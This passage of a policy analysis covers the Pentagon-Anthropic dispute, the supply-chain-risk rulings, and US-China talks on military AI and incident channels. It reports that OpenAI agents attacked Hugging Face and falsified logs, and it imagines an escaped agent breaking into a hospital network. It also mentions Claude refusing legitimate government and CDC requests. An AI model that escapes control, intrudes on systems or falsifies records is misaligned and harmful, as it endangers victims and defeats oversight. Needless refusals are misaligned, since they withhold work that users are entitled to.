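The government has more practical power as a customer. It can stop buying from a company, and two supply-chain laws also let it keep the company's products out of some of its contractors' work. It used both laws against Anthropic.

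### From Project Maven to "all lawful uses"

In June 2018, under pressure from its own staff, Google announced that it wouldn't renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees had signed a letter against the project. Google also promised not to develop AI for weapons. The government didn't punish Google. It continued the project with other companies, including Palantir, which built what is now called the Maven Smart System.

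Google and other companies later weakened their bans on military work. OpenAI removed its general ban on military use in January 2024, and Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies that November. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise about weapons, with its executives explaining that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. The argument that democracies should lead in AI had therefore begun to loosen companies' limits on military work as well as the government's safety rules.

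By 2026 Claude was part of Maven, the system Google had withdrawn from. Asia Times cites a Congressional Research Service report that American forces used Claude in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. It also cites Noor Hammad, an analyst at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, who wrote that Maven, with Claude inside it, helped the United States identify and strike 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many teams can check targets at once, so each team may have had longer. Still, the pace shows how narrow Anthropic's restriction was, since the company objected to weapons that kill without human control but allowed its model to help people choose targets very quickly.

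### Anthropic's two limits

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses" before Claude could join GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, whom the administration calls the secretary of war, ordered officials to put similar wording in every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

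Amodei's reason for the limit on weapons was mainly technical. He told the Pentagon that Claude couldn't yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. Anthropic also argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address". If that is right, a promise to use Claude only within the law protects Americans less than it seems to.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier could have a veto over the department. The Pentagon also said it didn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. So the dispute may have been more about what the Pentagon might want later than about any present plan.

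Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December that the Pentagon call them in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. He objected that a commander facing incoming missiles couldn't wait for a company to answer. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had wanted any other role in operational decisions.

Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it didn't, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. The two threats don't fit together well, because the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second implies that it is indispensable.

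Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth forbade every company that does business with the military from having "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on their draft contract.

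### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws that define a supply chain risk differently, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of them in separate courts. The older law covers the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic on the older law. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers, but not that it could try to cut Anthropic off from every other company that works for the military.

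The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the 2018 law on 25 September, by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude not to perform certain tasks as manipulating the product, whatever Anthropic's motive. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges also relied on occasions when the model had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since fixed the problem.

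The majority has a point that a buyer needs to know whether a product will work, whatever the seller intends. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But that worry could apply to any language model and is mainly a reason to test the product or buy a different one. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

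The ruling could affect every major developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. Under the White House accord, six companies promised to prevent their models from breaking into other systems. On the majority's reading, a company that keeps this promise through training might be manipulating its product. The secretary would still have to find a serious risk that he couldn't reduce by milder means, but the judges deferred heavily to Hegseth on that finding. Anthropic told the court that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

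On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026), and the court had not announced a decision by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to the request, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

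Until then, both rulings stand. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with Anthropic is unlawful.

Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for "war activities" (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He also complained that Anthropic forbids "battlefield management" and weapons development, which goes well beyond the two limits in the court record. Either he was describing Anthropic's terms loosely or they have changed since.

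Anthropic had gone public the day before at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. It had told the California court that the government's measures could cost it billions in 2026 revenue, but investors evidently thought it would survive. A small company that depends on military contracts would find it much harder to refuse.

### The two systems side by side

The table sets the American arrangements beside the Chinese ones.

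| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Power to compel | Priority orders under the Defense Production Act, untested on AI models; exclusion from military work | Laws on intelligence and data; party influence over companies |
| Ability to refuse in public | A company can refuse and go to court, but may lose government business | No known case among leading developers |
| Barriers to new suppliers | Security clearance, which took Anthropic 18 months; approval for cloud systems | Often three years in business; secrecy clearance; limits on foreign investment |
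| Data and chips | The best chips; data from recent wars; legal limits on using Americans' data | Fewer advanced chips; broad legal access to companies' data |
| Independent testing | The Pentagon and cloud companies test models before use, mostly in secret | The PLA doesn't publish whether systems pass its tests |
| Legal limits on military use | The Constitution, the laws of war and Pentagon policy; courts can hear some disputes | The laws of war; no court can overrule the party's leaders |

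Neither country has much independent testing of military AI, because the buyer usually runs or commissions the tests. But American developers have the advantage of being able to publicly dispute the buyer's interpretation of the results.

American law also restricts autonomous weapons less than the last row might suggest. The Pentagon's directive on them, updated in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, although most need approval from senior officials. A defence secretary can also rewrite the directive. Anthropic's contract was stricter than the law, so changing it to allow "all lawful uses" would have removed a real limit.

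### Does control of companies make the PLA faster?

People who think China's system gives it an advantage can point to Xi's power to make military AI a priority for ministries, banks and regional governments at the same time. Regional governments have already helped to pay for a private maker of combat drones. The state can also demand a company's data with little risk of a court fight, and a Chinese chief executive who published a statement like Amodei's would risk far more than the loss of a contract.

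These powers would matter most in a war, when Beijing could order the best engineers at Alibaba or DeepSeek to work for the PLA. But the American system also changes in wartime. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's designation while the case went on. The judges didn't want to manage how the Pentagon obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. An American company that resisted an order during a war over Taiwan could expect the courts to defer to the government at least as much.

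The PLA's peacetime contracts give little sign that the state simply takes what it needs. The wait for secrecy clearance and its cost deter start-ups, and limits on foreign investment exclude some of the companies that attracted the most capital. The Pentagon also took a long time to clear Anthropic, so slow vetting isn't unique to China.

Corruption and false bids like 100 Trust's cause further delay. Political control may make them worse, because junior officials find it harder to question a supplier with powerful friends. The United States has also had procurement scandals, but losing bidders and journalists have a better chance of exposing them there than in China.

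The PLA also learns less about how its systems perform. It has fought no major war since 1979, so it depends on exercises and on reports from suppliers and officers, who both have reasons to report success. Chinese military researchers do criticise DeepSeek's models in print, but it is much less clear that their warnings reach the officers who sign the contracts, or that those officers would delay a project their superiors wanted.

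Large developers such as Alibaba have much more to fear from American sanctions than small contractors do, so the PLA may get more help from contractors that can install existing models than from developers that could build better ones. This is plausible but hard to prove, since a large developer that did help would want to hide it.

The PLA can use good models mainly because they are available to download, rather than because of state control. It could download DeepSeek's models just as easily if DeepSeek were a French company.

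On the available evidence, party control makes it more certain that the PLA could call on a company in an emergency, but it hasn't clearly helped the PLA to adopt AI sooner. This year, American forces used a frontier model in two major operations, while the House committees that investigated the PLA's interest in DeepSeek identified no live operation involving it. The comparison is skewed towards the United States because it was at war and its use of Claude became public, whereas China may have systems that nobody outside the country has seen.

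### Does refusal slow the American military?

A single company's refusal has not hindered the Pentagon much so far. Project Maven continued after Google left, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

This would change if one developer were far ahead of the rest. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier who can withhold or put conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk even if it has no wish to do harm. The argument is strong when the military depends on one model. It is also a good reason to keep several suppliers, as the Pentagon did in its July 2025 awards.

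The government's response to the refusal probably caused more disruption than the refusal did. In March, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude from all their systems within 180 days, including systems used for work Anthropic did not object to. Some agencies still wanted the company's technology. The National Security Agency began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

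Seventeen former national security officials, including Jake Sullivan, warned the D.C. Circuit that its ruling could limit the government's access to advanced AI while the United States competes with China. They also expect developers to adopt fewer safeguards if the Pentagon could respond to any it dislikes with a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Many of them served under presidents whom Trump opposes, but the incentive they describe would be much the same under any president.

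The military can also learn from a refusal, because a developer has seen its model fail in ways that a buyer may not have thought to test. When Amodei said that Claude wasn't ready to control lethal weapons, he was giving a technical opinion as well as a moral one. His warning was more credible because he gave up revenue to make it. Buyers' complaints can also improve a system. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that its commercial version of Claude refused some legitimate prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this.

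There is no public evidence yet that a refusal has made an American weapon safer or more reliable. If the Pentagon responds to a supplier's warning by finding another supplier that doesn't give one, the weapon stays as unreliable as before. Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater", according to an internal memo that The Information published, but OpenAI is a competitor of his company.

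A company's refusal therefore protects the public only while the other leading companies also refuse, and competition for contracts gives each of them a reason to comply. Congress could remove that pressure by limiting domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons by law. Such a law would also answer Hegseth's strongest objection, because elected officials would set the limits and no commander would have to ask a company for permission.

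## US-China talks on AI risk and on human control of weapons

Congress could limit the Pentagon's use of AI but not the PLA's, so limits on both militaries would require an agreement between Washington and Beijing. So far, the use of nuclear weapons is the only military decision that both governments have said in writing people should control. They have also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, though most of its details are undecided. Their accounts of their latest meeting differ.

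### From Geneva to Lima

Researchers at Fudan University trace the official talks to a meeting between Biden and Xi in San Francisco in November 2023. Officials then met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued no joint statement. The Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry.

The two sides also had different ideas of what the talks were for. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American team and treated AI as a specialised security problem. China seemed to see the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once been. That precedent is worrying because China suspended the climate talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then House Speaker, visited Taiwan.

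Biden and Xi met again in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported the leaders' view that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The governments also called for prudence in developing military AI, without naming anything that either army should avoid.

The Lima statement is the firmest commitment the two countries have made on military AI, because each government published it. But it is narrow, and both governments probably gave up little by making it, since neither was known to want a machine to decide on a nuclear launch. It doesn't cover the software that detects missiles or recommends a response, so a president could make the decision himself but base it on a false warning from an AI system.

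The official AI dialogue then lapsed. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without one.

### The texts of May and September 2026

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers Boeing aircraft, beef and soybeans but doesn't mention AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent talked with Chinese officials in September about sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, so the omission doesn't mean that Washington disagreed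 about the dialogue.

The American and Chinese statements from the Washington summit later that month match almost word for word. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Each describes a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. They differ slightly on the timing of the next exchange, which is "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text.

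The two governments also use different names for the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept using "AI". The difference matters only if the terms cover different systems. Many researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, and a reporting rule limited to such AI would not cover any incident so far.

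The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". It doesn't connect the memorandum to AI, but the memorandum could matter as much as the AI channel because military officers would be among the first to respond to an unexplained attack.

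### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent described their agreement on military decisions to CNBC in three ways, according to AsiaOne. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI shouldn't be autonomous for "major military actions", and that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

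These are different promises. A ship's gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile would break the first but probably not the other two. A war in which a general approved the opening attack and software chose every later target would not break the third, so either army could accept that promise without changing much.

The Chinese readout is vaguer. According to Global Times (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. In this passage he doesn't announce an agreement or mention weapons or military decisions. Trump told NBC that he and Xi agreed it was good to have guardrails, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The two leaders and Vladimir Putin also signed a declaration that day promising a dialogue on nuclear risks,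 with no date. The newspaper's account of the declaration includes no commitment on AI.

The Chinese readout neither confirms nor contradicts Bessent. Xi may well have agreed in conversation, since he had accepted a similar principle for nuclear weapons in Lima. But Bessent presented the agreement as a major achievement of the trip, and because it isn't in writing, American diplomats would have nothing to cite if the PLA later appeared to break it.

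It is unclear whether the officials' dialogue held its November round. The Straits Times reported that Bessent had expected the two sides to compare methods of testing models before release. The presidents' own conversation may have counted as the exchange, but neither Bessent's later remarks nor the Chinese readout mentions a separate session on AI, any exchange of test methods, or a working incident channel. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry did announce that the new US-China Board of Trade had met by video on 13 November. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

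### How an incident channel would work

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and start a war. The September agreement on AI has no comparable definition of an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it isn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

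If an AI agent built by an American company escaped from a test and got into a hospital's network in Chengdu, the US government could not warn China until the company reported the incident. Consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems for reporting serious incidents. California's law usually gives developers 15 days to report one, while the hospital might have to tell the Chinese authorities within hours. China could therefore spend two weeks investigating an attack before the US government learned that an American agent was responsible.

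The company may not know either. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that they were probably responsible, according to its technical report of August 2026.

Officials would then have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to report. Triolo thinks the likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's test but perhaps not Chan's. A low threshold would produce many trivial messages, but it would give staff practice before an emergency.

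A call may also go unanswered, as in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined one from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Technical staff might find it easier to answer, because talking to them is less of a political gesture. Triolo suggests placing them in existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. Washington could use its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but China's nearest equivalent is a network of several institutions, so Beijing would have to choose one. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thinks that both countries' leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

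Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that unless agencies have the authority to evaluate models, set thresholds and approve the next steps, a leader's endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process".

The message could include the time of the intrusion, the internet addresses the agent used and a way to block it. The hospital would also want to know which software flaw let the agent in. But American hospitals may have the same flaw, and telling Beijing about it could help Chinese hackers. The two sides could agree to share what is needed to stop an agent at once and to withhold details of the flaw until the software's maker has fixed it. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

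A government that had ordered an attack could also use the channel to falsely call it an accident. Computer logs might help to settle the matter, but an attacker can falsify them, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Practical help in stopping the agent, and a record of honest warnings about smaller incidents, would probably do more to convince the recipient. The need to build that record is a good reason to start with a low threshold for warnings.

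Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, want a standing forum that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which officers from the two countries discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. But China cancelled the maritime talks too after Pelosi's visit, and they resumed only in April 2024.

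### What Beijing asks for

Chinese officials usually pair AI governance with AI development. In May the foreign ministry said the two countries should "promote the development and improve the governance" of AI. In September Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative also opposes exclusive blocs and unilateral measures that keep other countries from developing AI.

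Beijing sees American chip controls and AI safety as one subject, whereas Washington prefers to discuss safety without negotiating over the controls. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the November rule on rented chips, which came out three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank tied to China's Ministry of State Security, has proposed that the two countries develop shared terms for AI risks. Much of the trouble so far has come from unclear wording. The September texts don't define an "incident", and Xi's phrase "human control" is also ambiguous. Agreeing on definitions would not require either country to give up any technology, but it could take years, and a government that wanted to look cooperative without doing much could prolong the process.

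Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University, argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. Her position is more promising than making talks conditional on an end to chip controls, but it isn't necessarily the government's.

### Leverage and trust

Anthropic expects safety talks to go best when America is far ahead. Chan's observation that confidence in the lead gives Trump room to approve talks somewhat supports this, but it explains America's willingness to talk more than it explains why China would make concessions. The opposite claim is that the controls meant to preserve the lead destroy the trust that talks require. He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization, made a mild version of this claim to Global Times, saying that Washington must address the "negative factors" it has introduced, or relations could deteriorate further.

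US chip controls haven't stopped China from talking about AI risk, contrary to the strong version of the trust argument. China attended the Bletchley summit, the Geneva talks and the Lima meeting after the United States had imposed its first broad chip controls. In Shenzhen, Xi called for more coordination on AI safety within days of the new chip rule. The controls may, however, have limited what China will say. Nothing agreed so far requires either country to show the other its models or test results.

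There isn't much evidence for the leverage argument either. Kahl estimates that the American lead has shrunk over the past few years, yet the two countries agreed on an incident channel only in September 2026. The break-ins that summer probably explain the agreement better than the size of the lead does. None of the published texts offers China more chips or better access to models in return for safety commitments, so nobody has really tested what the United States could get from China by using its lead.

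McGuire thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. Chan considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future. If they are right, Washington doesn't need much leverage or trust for now. A country that warns its rival about an escaped AI agent protects itself, because the rival might otherwise retaliate.

### Who signed the declarations on military AI

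Other countries have tried to set rules for military AI through a series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call for responsible use. A similar number endorsed a more detailed document in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of principles, and neither the United States nor China did.

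The United States wrote its own political declaration in 2023, which more than 50 countries have endorsed. It calls for careful testing, oversight by senior officials and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. China and Russia have not joined. The first version also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the final one did not. None of these documents is legally binding.

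China says it supports a ban on some autonomous weapons, but it defines those weapons very narrowly. In a 2022 paper for talks at the United Nations, it called a weapon unacceptable if it is lethal, operates without human control for its entire mission, can't be stopped, kills indiscriminately, and can learn to exceed what people expect of it. If a weapon must meet all five conditions, a drone with an off switch would be allowed. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't ban them either, so each country could sincerely endorse human control while building weapons that find and attack their own targets.

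### What each side could check

Military software, like a data centre, can look the same from outside whatever it is doing, so a rival may not be able to tell whether it advises or replaces an officer. The table shows how this problem affects promises that the US and China have made or discussed.

| Promise | What the other side could check | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides whether to use nuclear weapons | Published doctrine and official statements | How far AI shaped the warning or advice that the person received |
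| A person is involved in every major military operation | Very little before a war | Whether that person had time to consider the decision |
| Each government reports serious AI incidents | Whether it received warnings about incidents on its own networks | Incidents that never left the other country's laboratories |
| Developers test models before release | Published results, and its own tests of open-weight models | Tests of closed models and of those used only inside a company |

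Incident reporting is the easiest of these to check, at least in part, because the victim of an intrusion eventually learns whether anyone warned it. Testing is the next easiest. American officials can download many Chinese models and repeat the tests, but Chinese officials can't do the same with most leading American models, so Washington would have to offer some other form of access to make the arrangement equal.

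The promise Bessent described is among the hardest to check. An army could record who approved each attack and how long they took, and show selected records to the other side. But the records would reveal how it fights, and the other side couldn't be sure they were complete. Either army could begin without the other by publishing which decisions it reserves for people. Liao told VOA that concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or prolong a war are still lacking. The two governments could work on those together without opening any military computers to inspection.
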